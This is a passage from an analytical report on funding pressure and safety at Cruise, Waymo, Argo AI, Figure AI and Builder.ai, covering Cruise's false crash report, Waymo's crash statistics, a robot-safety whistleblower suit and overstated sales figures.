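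Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence reviewed to date "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees sought to mislead regulators or hide the details from them. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a fundamental misunderstanding of the company's duty to be open with the government and the public. It thought a cover-up implausible because Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to city officials on the same day. Some evidence suggested that two senior employees had felt relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging, but the firm reasoned that their relief did not prove an earlier plan to deceive.

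The firm worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. It could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and several contractors who had been at the scene declined to speak or did not reply. The firm concluded that the evidence does not establish deception, which is a weaker claim than that nobody intended to deceive.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted responsibility for a federal crime, giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). Prosecutors filed a charge but agreed not to take it to trial as long as Cruise paid $500,000, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually for three years. They treated Cruise leniently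 partly because it had cooperated and published Quinn Emanuel's report, and because the employees it held responsible had left.

The admission and Quinn Emanuel's earlier conclusion about good faith mostly concern different acts. The conclusion rested on the briefings, where employees had tried to show the video, while the charge concerned the written report. Prosecutors accepted that technical problems had stopped the relevant part of the video from playing for NHTSA, but objected that Cruise then filed an incomplete account and did not correct it in the ten-day report.

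Quinn Emanuel had also examined the written reports and attributed their omissions to poor supervision and a misreading of the rules. One of Cruise's lawyers had argued internally that the reports only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened. The criminal charge, however, required intent. Prosecutors did not publicly say which employees had that intent, and companies often accept such agreements to avoid a trial. Cruise's admission is therefore strong evidence that the written report was false, but weaker evidence of what any particular employee was thinking.

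### Penalties and closure

Cruise stopped all driverless operations in late October 2023 and recalled 950 vehicles in November to change how they responded to collisions. Vogt and his co-founder, Dan Kan, resigned that month. Cruise wrote in a blog post about the investigation that nine more people left in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. GM also laid off about 900 people, 24% of Cruise's staff.

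NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. The settlement put Cruise under at least two years of supervision, with quarterly meetings, ABC News reported in *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty after failing to fully report crash involving pedestrian*. To settle with the utilities commission, Cruise first offered $75,000 and later $112,500. It also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews.

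The three government penalties total about $2.1 million, while GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion after the crash. Losing its permit and regulators' trust harmed Cruise far more than the fines did.

GM at first tried to save the business. It appointed a chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, who could veto any expansion, even of cars with human drivers. Cruise began testing again in Phoenix in 2024 with people behind the wheel. But on 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance program. Barra had wanted Cruise to work on driver assistance before Ammann left.

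### How much the money explains

The SoftBank tranche could have encouraged Cruise to open its service too early. In the weeks around the 2022 launch, $1.35 billion depended on the cars being ready, a new chief executive had just taken over, and employees were arguing about whether the cars were ready. However, Cruise had delayed the launch about three years past GM's 2019 target, although the money was already on offer. No known document or witness connects the launch decision to SoftBank's payment.

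SoftBank's contract is a poor explanation for what happened in 2023. If the tranche had set Cruise's schedule, Cruise should have slowed down after GM took over the commitment in March 2022, but it expanded faster. SoftBank had been gone for about 18 months when the crash happened, and its condition had never required a particular revenue or number of cities.

Pressure from GM is more plausible. Two former employees told Mathews that they sensed GM was watching. One said the message was "GM expects us to produce" and also described a belief that Waymo was better. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years, and Barra promoted its expansion to analysts on the morning of the DMV's suspension. Yet nobody has produced an instruction from GM to put cars on the road before they were safe. As at Uber, the pressure employees described came through a corporate owner rather than a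 venture fund.

Founder control does not explain the failure either. GM executives held four of Cruise's seven board seats, and Barra chaired the board. Cruise regularly reported its mileage and major incidents to GM. But GM left relations with regulators to Cruise's managers, and Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely operated independently. When GM did intervene, it helped. It urged Cruise to mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, although one of Cruise's lawyers had thought that unnecessary.

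Expanding more slowly might not have prevented the crash. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. With half as many cars on the road, Cruise might have gone about twice as long before such an accident, but the fault would still have been in the software. Tests with a dummy lying close to the car might have revealed the fault. If the former employee was right that staff knew the cars had trouble seeing low objects, Cruise had a reason to run such tests. Neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel investigated whether growth targets had limited testing, because their reviews did not cover Cruise's wider safety practices.

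The evidence about the incomplete disclosures is much better, and it points mainly to Cruise's leaders and lawyers. The planned expansion gave them a reason to fear bad news, but the messages Quinn Emanuel quoted from that night were about headlines and blame, not revenue or investors. Cruise was not short of money or staff. It had almost 4,000 employees, but it left a paralegal to decide whether the ten-day report on the worst crash in its history needed any changes.

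## Waymo and Argo AI: two heavily funded developers with different outcomes

Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise are well documented largely because their cars hurt people and investigators then examined their records. Every serious developer of self-driving cars has needed a lot of money, so a study of only the failures will find heavy funding behind each one. Waymo and Argo AI provide a partial check on conclusions drawn from Uber and Cruise. Waymo raised about $27 billion in four rounds and now runs driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had no known safety scandal but closed in October 2022 because its owners stopped funding it.

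### Who pays for Waymo

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and became a separate company under Alphabet in 2016. It first sold shares to outsiders in 2020. Alphabet has put money into every round since:

| Round | Amount | Investors besides Alphabet | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2020 | $3 billion | Silver Lake, Canada's public pension fund, Mubadala, Magna, Andreessen Horowitz, AutoNation, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Perry Creek | Not announced |
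| June 2021 | $2.5 billion | Mostly the same group, with Tiger Global and Temasek | Not announced |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Fidelity, Perry Creek, Silver Lake, Tiger Global, T. Rowe Price | Reportedly over $45 billion |
| February 2026 | $16 billion | Led by Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia; others included Andreessen Horowitz, Mubadala Capital, Silver Lake, Tiger Global, T. Rowe Price, Fidelity and Temasek | $126 billion |

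Alphabet remains the majority investor, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet would supply $13 billion of the latest round, but Waymo did not confirm this. If the figure is right, outsiders paid about $3 billion for roughly 2.4% of the company. They could hardly have forced a launch date on Waymo with a stake that small.

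Alphabet can also afford to wait. Its Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). At that rate the division would use up $16 billion in about two years.

In October 2026 Waymo also borrowed money for the first time. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) described a $5 billion loan led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street, reportedly priced at 5.25 percentage points over a benchmark interest rate. That margin alone costs about $260 million a year. Lenders, unlike shareholders, expect payment on schedule, so the loan adds a kind of pressure that Waymo had not faced before.

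### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

California issues permits for driverless cars, but Waymo itself judges whether a particular version of its system is ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes each decision as applying to a specific configuration in a specific setting. Waymo has to decide again when it changes the software, expands the service area or removes the vehicle operator. The standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a term from automotive engineering. Staff are supposed to weigh all the test results together and apply expert judgment rather than rely on a single score.

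A safety case is the written argument that a system meets this standard. Waymo (2023) divides the hazards a safety case must cover into three groups: architectural, such as a failed sensor; behavioural, such as misjudging a cyclist; and operational, which arise while the service is running. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo approves a deployment by assessing residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. Reviewers apply twelve criteria, which Waymo (2025) published in the hope that other developers and regulators would use them.

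In one simulated test, Waymo compares its software with an imaginary driver who is never impaired and is always watching the hazard. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The Waymo Safety Board, an internal group, helps resolve safety issues and approves new safety activities, according to Waymo (2020). Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited Waymo's safety case programme and the remote staff who advise its cars. An audit like this can establish that a company has sound procedures, but it cannot guarantee that the company will make the right decision about the next software release.

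### What the crash studies measured

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that every operator must file with NHTSA, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways.

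Over that distance, human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's cars were in three, 95% fewer. For crashes with any injury, the figures were about 1,024 and 183, a reduction of 82%.

The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which shows how far chance could have shifted the result. Even 8.8 crashes would be 85% below the human figure, if that figure is right. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

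The reductions differ a good deal by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo employees wrote this analysis and the peer-reviewed papers behind it. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Most incidents were too minor, because companies must report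 even tiny scrapes. That left 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

In the next table, a ratio of 1 would mean that Waymo crashed as often as human drivers did:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
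| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Waymo was hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are based on four crashes combined, too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers.

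Waymo also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers in a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, that compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Swiss Re compared Waymo only with people driving recent models, so the modern safety features of new cars probably explain little of the difference.

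### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo and the IIHS give very different estimates of how often human drivers have injury crashes in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, which raises its figure by almost half. It also gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy. The IIHS made neither adjustment and covered the whole urban area around the city.

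Both choices are defensible, and Waymo does better than human drivers under either. But in San Francisco, Waymo's method shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while the institute's shows about 76%. For all police-reportable crashes there, the institute found a reduction of only 35%. The basic finding that Waymo's cars crash less often is therefore more certain than the percentages in its publicity.

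Empty cars complicate the comparison too. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from all operators and estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human-driven vehicles. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed were also down 82%. This is fairly convincing, because Jang's estimate concerns how severe crashes are, not how often they happen.

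Other critics think the average driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* makes this point but accepts that beating the average would still save many lives. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older miles may be of little use in judging the cars now on the road.

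Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic for *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that no one has enough data "to know anything about fatalities yet". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put the American death rate at 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

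Scanlon and his co-authors all work for Waymo, but they call for independent researchers to get access to data and check the results. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data for such checks. The IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage from every operator, and Waymo supports more robust reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were or might have been police-reportable, most of them in San Francisco. Cruise had reported about five million driverless miles, which implies roughly eight crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's rate of 1.56 in San Francisco. The true gap could be much smaller, because Cruise's mileage is only a company-reported milestone and its cars may have driven in harder conditions. Still, both companies had billions of dollars, so money alone would not explain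 such a difference.

### Recalls, school buses and freeways

Most of the official action against Waymo has concerned dangerous driving that hurt nobody, which crash statistics do not count. Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 to change their software after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA closed its investigation that July.

The school bus problem was harder to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some of them after the company had updated its software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

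In the same month, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. The NTSB and NHTSA both opened investigations. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its findings on the Tempe crash, so it may not publish its conclusions on Waymo until 2027.

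The most serious restriction so far came on 11 November 2026, when California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered a closed construction zone on a highway near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, though the order covered only California (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

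Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May that year after similar incidents. It made corrections and gradually resumed from late July, but the DMV found that the company's cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo had therefore approved a repair that didn't work, despite its readiness process. The crash studies could not have revealed this problem, because they all either excluded freeways or had too few freeway miles to analyse.

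Critics of very large rounds might see a connection with Waymo's February 2026 round. In its announcement, the company promised "unprecedented velocity" and more than 20 additional cities. More than a third of all the driverless miles it has driven in its four oldest markets came in the first half of 2026. But Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, three months before the round, and no known document connects investors to the decision to resume those rides in July. Waymo also gave up freeway rides in states that had not asked it to, which is easier for a company with billions of dollars in reserve.

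### Why Argo AI closed

Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo AI in Pittsburgh in 2016. Salesky had worked on Google's self-driving cars and Rander on Uber's. In early 2017, Ford promised to invest $1 billion in the company over five years. Volkswagen completed a $2.6 billion investment in 2020, made up of $1 billion in cash and its self-driving unit in Munich. The two carmakers then held equal stakes and together owned most of Argo, which was valued at about $7 billion. The ride-hailing company Lyft later took a small stake.

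In May 2022 Argo began running cars without a human driver in Miami and Austin, carrying only its own employees. On 26 October, Ford announced that Argo would close. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, which pushed it into a quarterly loss of $827 million. It said Argo had been unable to attract new investors and that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Ford preferred to spend on driver-assistance features it could sell sooner. Volkswagen also stopped investing, and each carmaker offered jobs to some of Argo's roughly 2,000 employees.

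Argo's known safety practices were fairly cautious. It normally put two trained people in each test car, as Uber had done before it removed the second operator. In 2022 it set up a council of outside safety experts, including Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, to advise managers. The council did not run the test programme.

Argo operated without human drivers for only about five months and published too little mileage for anyone to calculate a reliable crash rate. Cruise's record had also looked good to many people until October 2023. Argo had no scandal, which is some evidence of careful management but shows little about how its cars would have performed over several years of carrying the public.

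Nobody was hurt in Argo's driverless launch, and no known testimony or document connects it to fundraising, although the timing could look suspicious because Argo would soon need to show progress to new investors. Argo's last year is therefore evidence against the idea that a shortage of money reliably makes developers reckless.

### What could explain the difference

The most obvious difference is the owners' patience. Alphabet has funded Waymo since 2009, mostly with advertising profits, while Ford gave up on Argo after less than six years. That could explain why Waymo survived. It is less clear that patience made Waymo's cars safer, since Alphabet may have kept funding the company partly because the cars worked. GM was fairly patient with Cruise too, but that did not prevent the crash or the false report to NHTSA.

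Having two owners probably also made it harder for Argo to survive. The two carmakers held equal stakes and had to keep agreeing to pay, and either could end the plan by withdrawing. A single majority owner avoids that problem but not others. GM controlled Cruise and still closed it, and Uber owned its self-driving unit outright when the Tempe crash happened.

The pace of expansion may have more to do with safety. Waymo took 11 years to open a fully driverless service to the general public. It drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Cruise was preparing to enter several new cities within two years of its public launch. Argo was also cautious, but it closed before it had to decide how fast to expand. Waymo's freeway trouble came during its fastest growth, which is consistent with pace affecting safety, but a larger fleet would encounter more construction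 zones however well it drove.

The independence of safety staff is the hardest of these to compare. Waymo has an internal board and an outside audit of its procedures, and Argo had outside advisers. Public descriptions of these arrangements do not establish whether a safety manager at either company could have stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted.

Comparing two companies cannot show which of these differences mattered. Waymo also started earlier, had different engineers and could use Google's computing power, while Argo needed new investors in 2022, when rising interest rates had made them scarce. Any combination of these factors could explain the results. The outcomes are also hard to compare because Argo lost its backing before its safety had been properly tested. Waymo shows that a developer can raise very large rounds and still crash much less often than human drivers on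 city streets. But its outside investors had little control over it, so its record is weak evidence of what would happen if they had more.

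## Figure AI: a dispute over a safety plan shown to investors

Brett Adcock founded Figure AI in California in 2022 to build humanoid robots. Figure has no parent company like Alphabet to fund it, so it depends on outside investors far more than Waymo does. On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court. He alleges that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan, weakened the plan once they had committed their money, and dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

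Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on his claims, so most of what outsiders know about Figure's internal decisions comes from one side.

### The money and the plan

Figure raised $675 million in February 2024 at a valuation of $2.6 billion, from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. A year later it was reportedly seeking $1.5 billion at a valuation of nearly $40 billion (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025 Figure announced that it had more than $1 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its February 2024 valuation.

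Gruendel, who had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, worked at Figure for most of the time it was raising that money. The safety events in this table come from his complaint, mainly as relayed in Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, an article on a robotics blog:

| Date | Funding | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $675 million at $2.6 billion | |
| October 2024 | | Gruendel starts work and reports that Figure has no formal safety procedures |
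| Early 2025 | Figure reportedly seeks $1.5 billion | Adcock asks what it would take to put robots in homes; Gruendel writes a plan |
| Before the new round closes | Two prospective investors see a safety plan and later invest | |
| Late July 2025 | | Gruendel tests how hard the robot can hit, then receives a raise |
| By 2 September 2025 | Investors commit their money | Figure allegedly weakens the plan, Gruendel objects, and Figure dismisses him |
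| 16 September 2025 | Figure announces over $1 billion at $39 billion | |

Gruendel alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan the same month the round closed, according to Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could*. He had left by the time Figure announced the round. If his account is right, at least some investors must have closed their investments before the announcement. Companies often take money in several closings and announce the total later.

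The dates could matter a great deal. If Figure cut the plan before an investor signed and didn't mention it, the investor bought shares based on a false description. If Figure cut it afterwards, the description may have been true when the investor relied on it.

### What Gruendel says he found

Gruendel says that in his first week he found no system for reporting incidents or assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but told Gruendel they disliked written product requirements. Such a requirement might state how quickly an arm must stop when someone steps in front of it. Without one, a safety engineer has little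 to test the robot against and can't easily show that it has failed.

Gruendel also recalls a vice president telling him that staff would ignore his safety requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". Figure's stated values included "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless".

Gruendel alleges that in July 2025 he measured the force of blows from the F.02, the robot Figure was using at the time, and found them "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", based on a published limit. He estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

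ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, gives a different pain limit for each part of the body. The limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons. Twenty times that is 5,600 newtons, which would be twice the force needed to fracture a skull if fracture took 2,800. In laboratory tests on cadavers, skulls have fractured at roughly 2,000 newtons on the side of the head and 4,000 on the forehead, so his estimate is plausible for some blows. The limit for steady pressure on the forehead is lower, at 130 newtons. Twenty times that is 2,600 newtons, which could still break bone but is not twice the usual fracture force.

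Repeating the test would now be difficult because Figure melted down most of its F.02 robots in September 2026 to protect their design details. A court might have to rely on the original test records or on one of the surviving machines.

Gruendel says the robots had already endangered employees. One malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the stainless-steel door. Kalil reports that another robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Because Figure had no system for recording near misses, Gruendel believed that others were going unreported. Without a log of every incident, two near misses aren't enough to establish how often the robots malfunctioned.

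He then pressed for a certified emergency stop, a control that reliably halts the robot even when part of its normal control system has failed. An ordinary stop command may not work if it passes through the malfunctioning computer. According to Gruendel, Figure at first cooperated but later dropped the certification, and it removed a separate physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic".

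### Why factory standards fit home robots poorly

The main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, suits an arm bolted to a factory floor. The company that installs the arm studies the hazards of that workspace, then puts up a fence, adds sensors that slow the arm when someone approaches, or limits how hard the arm can push. Trained workers know where to stand. If someone presses the emergency stop, the brakes lock and the arm stays where it is.

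A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Having the robot kneel first might be safer, but the motors and balance software would have to keep working for another second or two, and they may be what has failed.

Homes add other problems because nobody inspects each kitchen before the robot arrives, and the people in it may be toddlers or frail adults who can't get out of the way. The pain limits in ISO/TS 15066 rely largely on tests with 100 healthy adults, so they are a poor guide to what would hurt a child. A robot strong enough to lift a full laundry basket may also be strong enough to injure someone. Figure's robots also learn many of their movements from data, so engineers can't list and test every movement in advance.

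ISO 13482, an older standard for personal care robots, predates companies' attempts to sell general-purpose humanoids. The International Organization for Standardization has begun work on a standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, but it is for industrial use. Gruendel therefore had to propose what counted as safe enough, not just check the F.02 against an accepted list, and this gave his managers more room to disagree with him in good faith.

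### What California law protects

All of Gruendel's claims rely on California law, which gives employees who report dangers stronger protection than federal law does. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm DDG, lists three claims.

The first comes under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which forbids employers to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The employee doesn't have to prove that the employer broke the law. An employee can report to a manager instead of a regulator, and the protection applies even if finding such problems is part of the job, as it is for a safety engineer.

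Gruendel must show that his warnings probably contributed to his dismissal, though they need not have been the only reason. Figure would then have to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for a legitimate reason.

His second claim, under section 98.6, is that Figure retaliated against him for complaining about working conditions. DDG notes that the law presumes retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of the complaint, although the employer can rebut this. Figure dismissed Gruendel about five weeks after the impact test and days after his most detailed written warnings. The third claim is for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, which judges developed to protect employees who uphold important public interests such as workplace safety. Gruendel is asking for lost pay, compensation for damage to his career,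 and punitive damages.

He still has to connect his warnings to a law. That should be fairly easy for the refrigerator incident, because California employers must keep workplaces safe and have a written programme for finding and correcting hazards. It may be harder for his warnings about future customers, since a company doesn't necessarily break the law by developing a product that isn't yet safe to sell or by failing to meet a voluntary industry standard.

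The strongest evidence for Gruendel is probably Figure's changing explanation for dismissing him. On 29 July, the day after the impact test, a vice president told him he was getting a $10,000 raise and praised his "continued growth and impact". On 2 September Figure dismissed him, citing a "change in business direction". After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance. A jury might conclude that Figure was looking for an excuse, although managers sometimes give a gentler reason than the real one when they dismiss someone.

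The raise also helps Figure a little, because Gruendel had been voicing concerns since the previous October and the company had evidently tolerated them for months. In June 2025 he had also written on LinkedIn that Figure's "safety-forward approach" consistently prioritised the highest risks. Figure's lawyers could use the post to argue that he was satisfied with the company's methods, although he was promoting the robot's battery and employees rarely criticise their employer in such posts.

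Federal law would have given him less help. An employee who suffers retaliation for a workplace safety complaint has only 30 days to file with the Labor Department and generally can't sue under the federal workplace safety law himself. The main federal protections for people who report securities fraud cover employees of listed companies or those who have gone to the SEC. An engineer at a private startup who tells only his boss that investors have been misled must therefore rely largely on state law.

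California has since added separate protections for some employees of frontier AI developers, but its general laws also apply to software safety. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, brought the same three claims and two others in June 2026, according to Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported Kim's allegation that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a safety presentation.

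### Did Figure mislead its investors?

Gizmodo quotes Gruendel as telling managers that weakening the safety plan "could be interpreted as fraudulent", and none of his three claims is for investor fraud. Kalil goes further, writing that Gruendel accuses Figure's executives of defrauding investors. Gruendel could win even if Figure never deceived an investor, because the law can also protect a reasonable warning about possible fraud. Figure could also have misled investors but dismissed him for an unrelated reason.

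To win a fraud suit, an investor would normally have to prove that Figure knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A safety plan is mostly a promise about the future. If Figure presented the plan intending to follow it, and later decided that the certification was too slow or expensive, it may have broken a promise without lying. The case would be much stronger if an email showed that Edelberg had decided to drop the certification before the presentation.

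Proving a loss would also be difficult, because there is no sign that Figure has since sold shares at a lower price. Regulators could bring a case without proving a loss, but they would still need evidence of deception.

Courts have also been sceptical of investors who sue over broad claims about safety. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan rejected a claim by GM's investors over Cruise's statement that its cars were "safer than a human driver". According to Alston & Bird (2025), the investors had not given enough facts to compare the cars meaningfully with human drivers. Gruendel's allegation would be easier to test, because someone could compare the plan that investors saw with the later version to see what Figure had removed.

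### What the investors wanted

Gruendel's account suggests weak oversight by investors more than pressure from them to ignore safety. Figure would have had little reason to show them a safety plan if they cared only about speed. Gizmodo reports that they liked the plan, although Gruendel doesn't seem to say that they had asked for one. They then apparently didn't find out, or didn't object, when Figure changed it.

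But Gruendel also alleges, Kalil reports, that managers blocked several risk-reduction measures because these would have made the robot look less impressive to investors. In the Uber and Cruise cases, nobody produced a statement from a manager that the company rejected a safety measure because of investors. Gruendel's claim comes closer to such a statement, but it is an allegation by a former employee who is suing the company.

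Both allegations can be true. An investor may like a careful safety plan and still be more impressed by a fast-moving robot without bulky guards. Managers may also have misjudged what investors wanted, in which case the prospect of funding would have weakened safety even though no investor had asked for weaker safety measures.

Investors could have made the plan harder to abandon by writing it into the contract. For example, they could have withheld part of the money until an outside laboratory certified the emergency stop, much as SoftBank tied a payment to Cruise's launch. But $1 billion bought only about 2.6% of Figure, and several investors shared that stake. With so many others eager to invest, each may have lacked the bargaining power to insist on such a condition.

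Figure has expanded quickly since Gruendel left. In October 2025 it introduced the Figure 03, which has soft coverings and a better-protected battery, and it had delivered more than 350 by April 2026. The next month Adcock said the company would soon lease robots to households for about $600 a month. In September it announced it would spend more than $3.5 billion on Nvidia chips by the following year, although it had raised about $1.9 billion in total. Unless its sales grow very fast, it will need another large round, and the new investors could ask to see the robots' test results as well as the safety plan.

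## Builder.ai: overstated sales at a heavily funded AI company

Sachin Dev Duggal founded Builder.ai in London in 2016 as Engineer.ai. It built smartphone apps for businesses and promised that AI would make ordering one as easy as ordering a pizza. The company raised more than $450 million, including $250 million in a May 2023 round led by the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft invested the same year, and the valuation reached about $1.5 billion. Two years later Builder.ai was insolvent, and its real sales were about a quarter of what it had told lenders to expect.

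Builder.ai's investors could have compared the sales it reported with the money its customers had paid. They would not have needed an engineer for this, as Figure's investors would have to judge its safety plan. Most of what outsiders know about Builder.ai's collapse comes from leaked documents and unnamed people who spoke to journalists, and no court has tested it.

### How the sales figures shrank

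In October 2024 Builder.ai borrowed $50 million from lenders led by Viola Credit, an Israeli firm. While seeking the loan, it forecast sales of $220 million for that year, according to Sun's *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors*. In December Duggal asked the board for more money. The directors had the accounts checked again and learned that sales would be closer to $100 million.

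By February 2025 the board had pushed Duggal out as chief executive, although he remained a director and kept his other title, "chief wizard". Manpreet Ratia of Jungle Ventures, one of the company's investors, replaced him. The board also approved a further $75 million of funding and brought in an independent auditor, who put 2024 sales at about $50 million.

Ratia also cut the 2023 sales figure, first to $140 million, and blamed resellers in the Middle East who had sold less than expected, according to Tech.eu's *AI unicorn Builder.ai confirms insolvency proceedings* (2025). Provisional accounts then reduced it much further, according to Financial Times reporting cited in DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*.

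| Year | Original figure | First revision | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $180 million | $140 million | about $45 million |
| 2024 | $220 million (forecast) | nearly $100 million | $50 million to $55 million |

The 2023 error is harder to excuse than a wrong forecast, which can be an honest mistake. Sales figures for a year that has already ended shouldn't be off by a factor of four.

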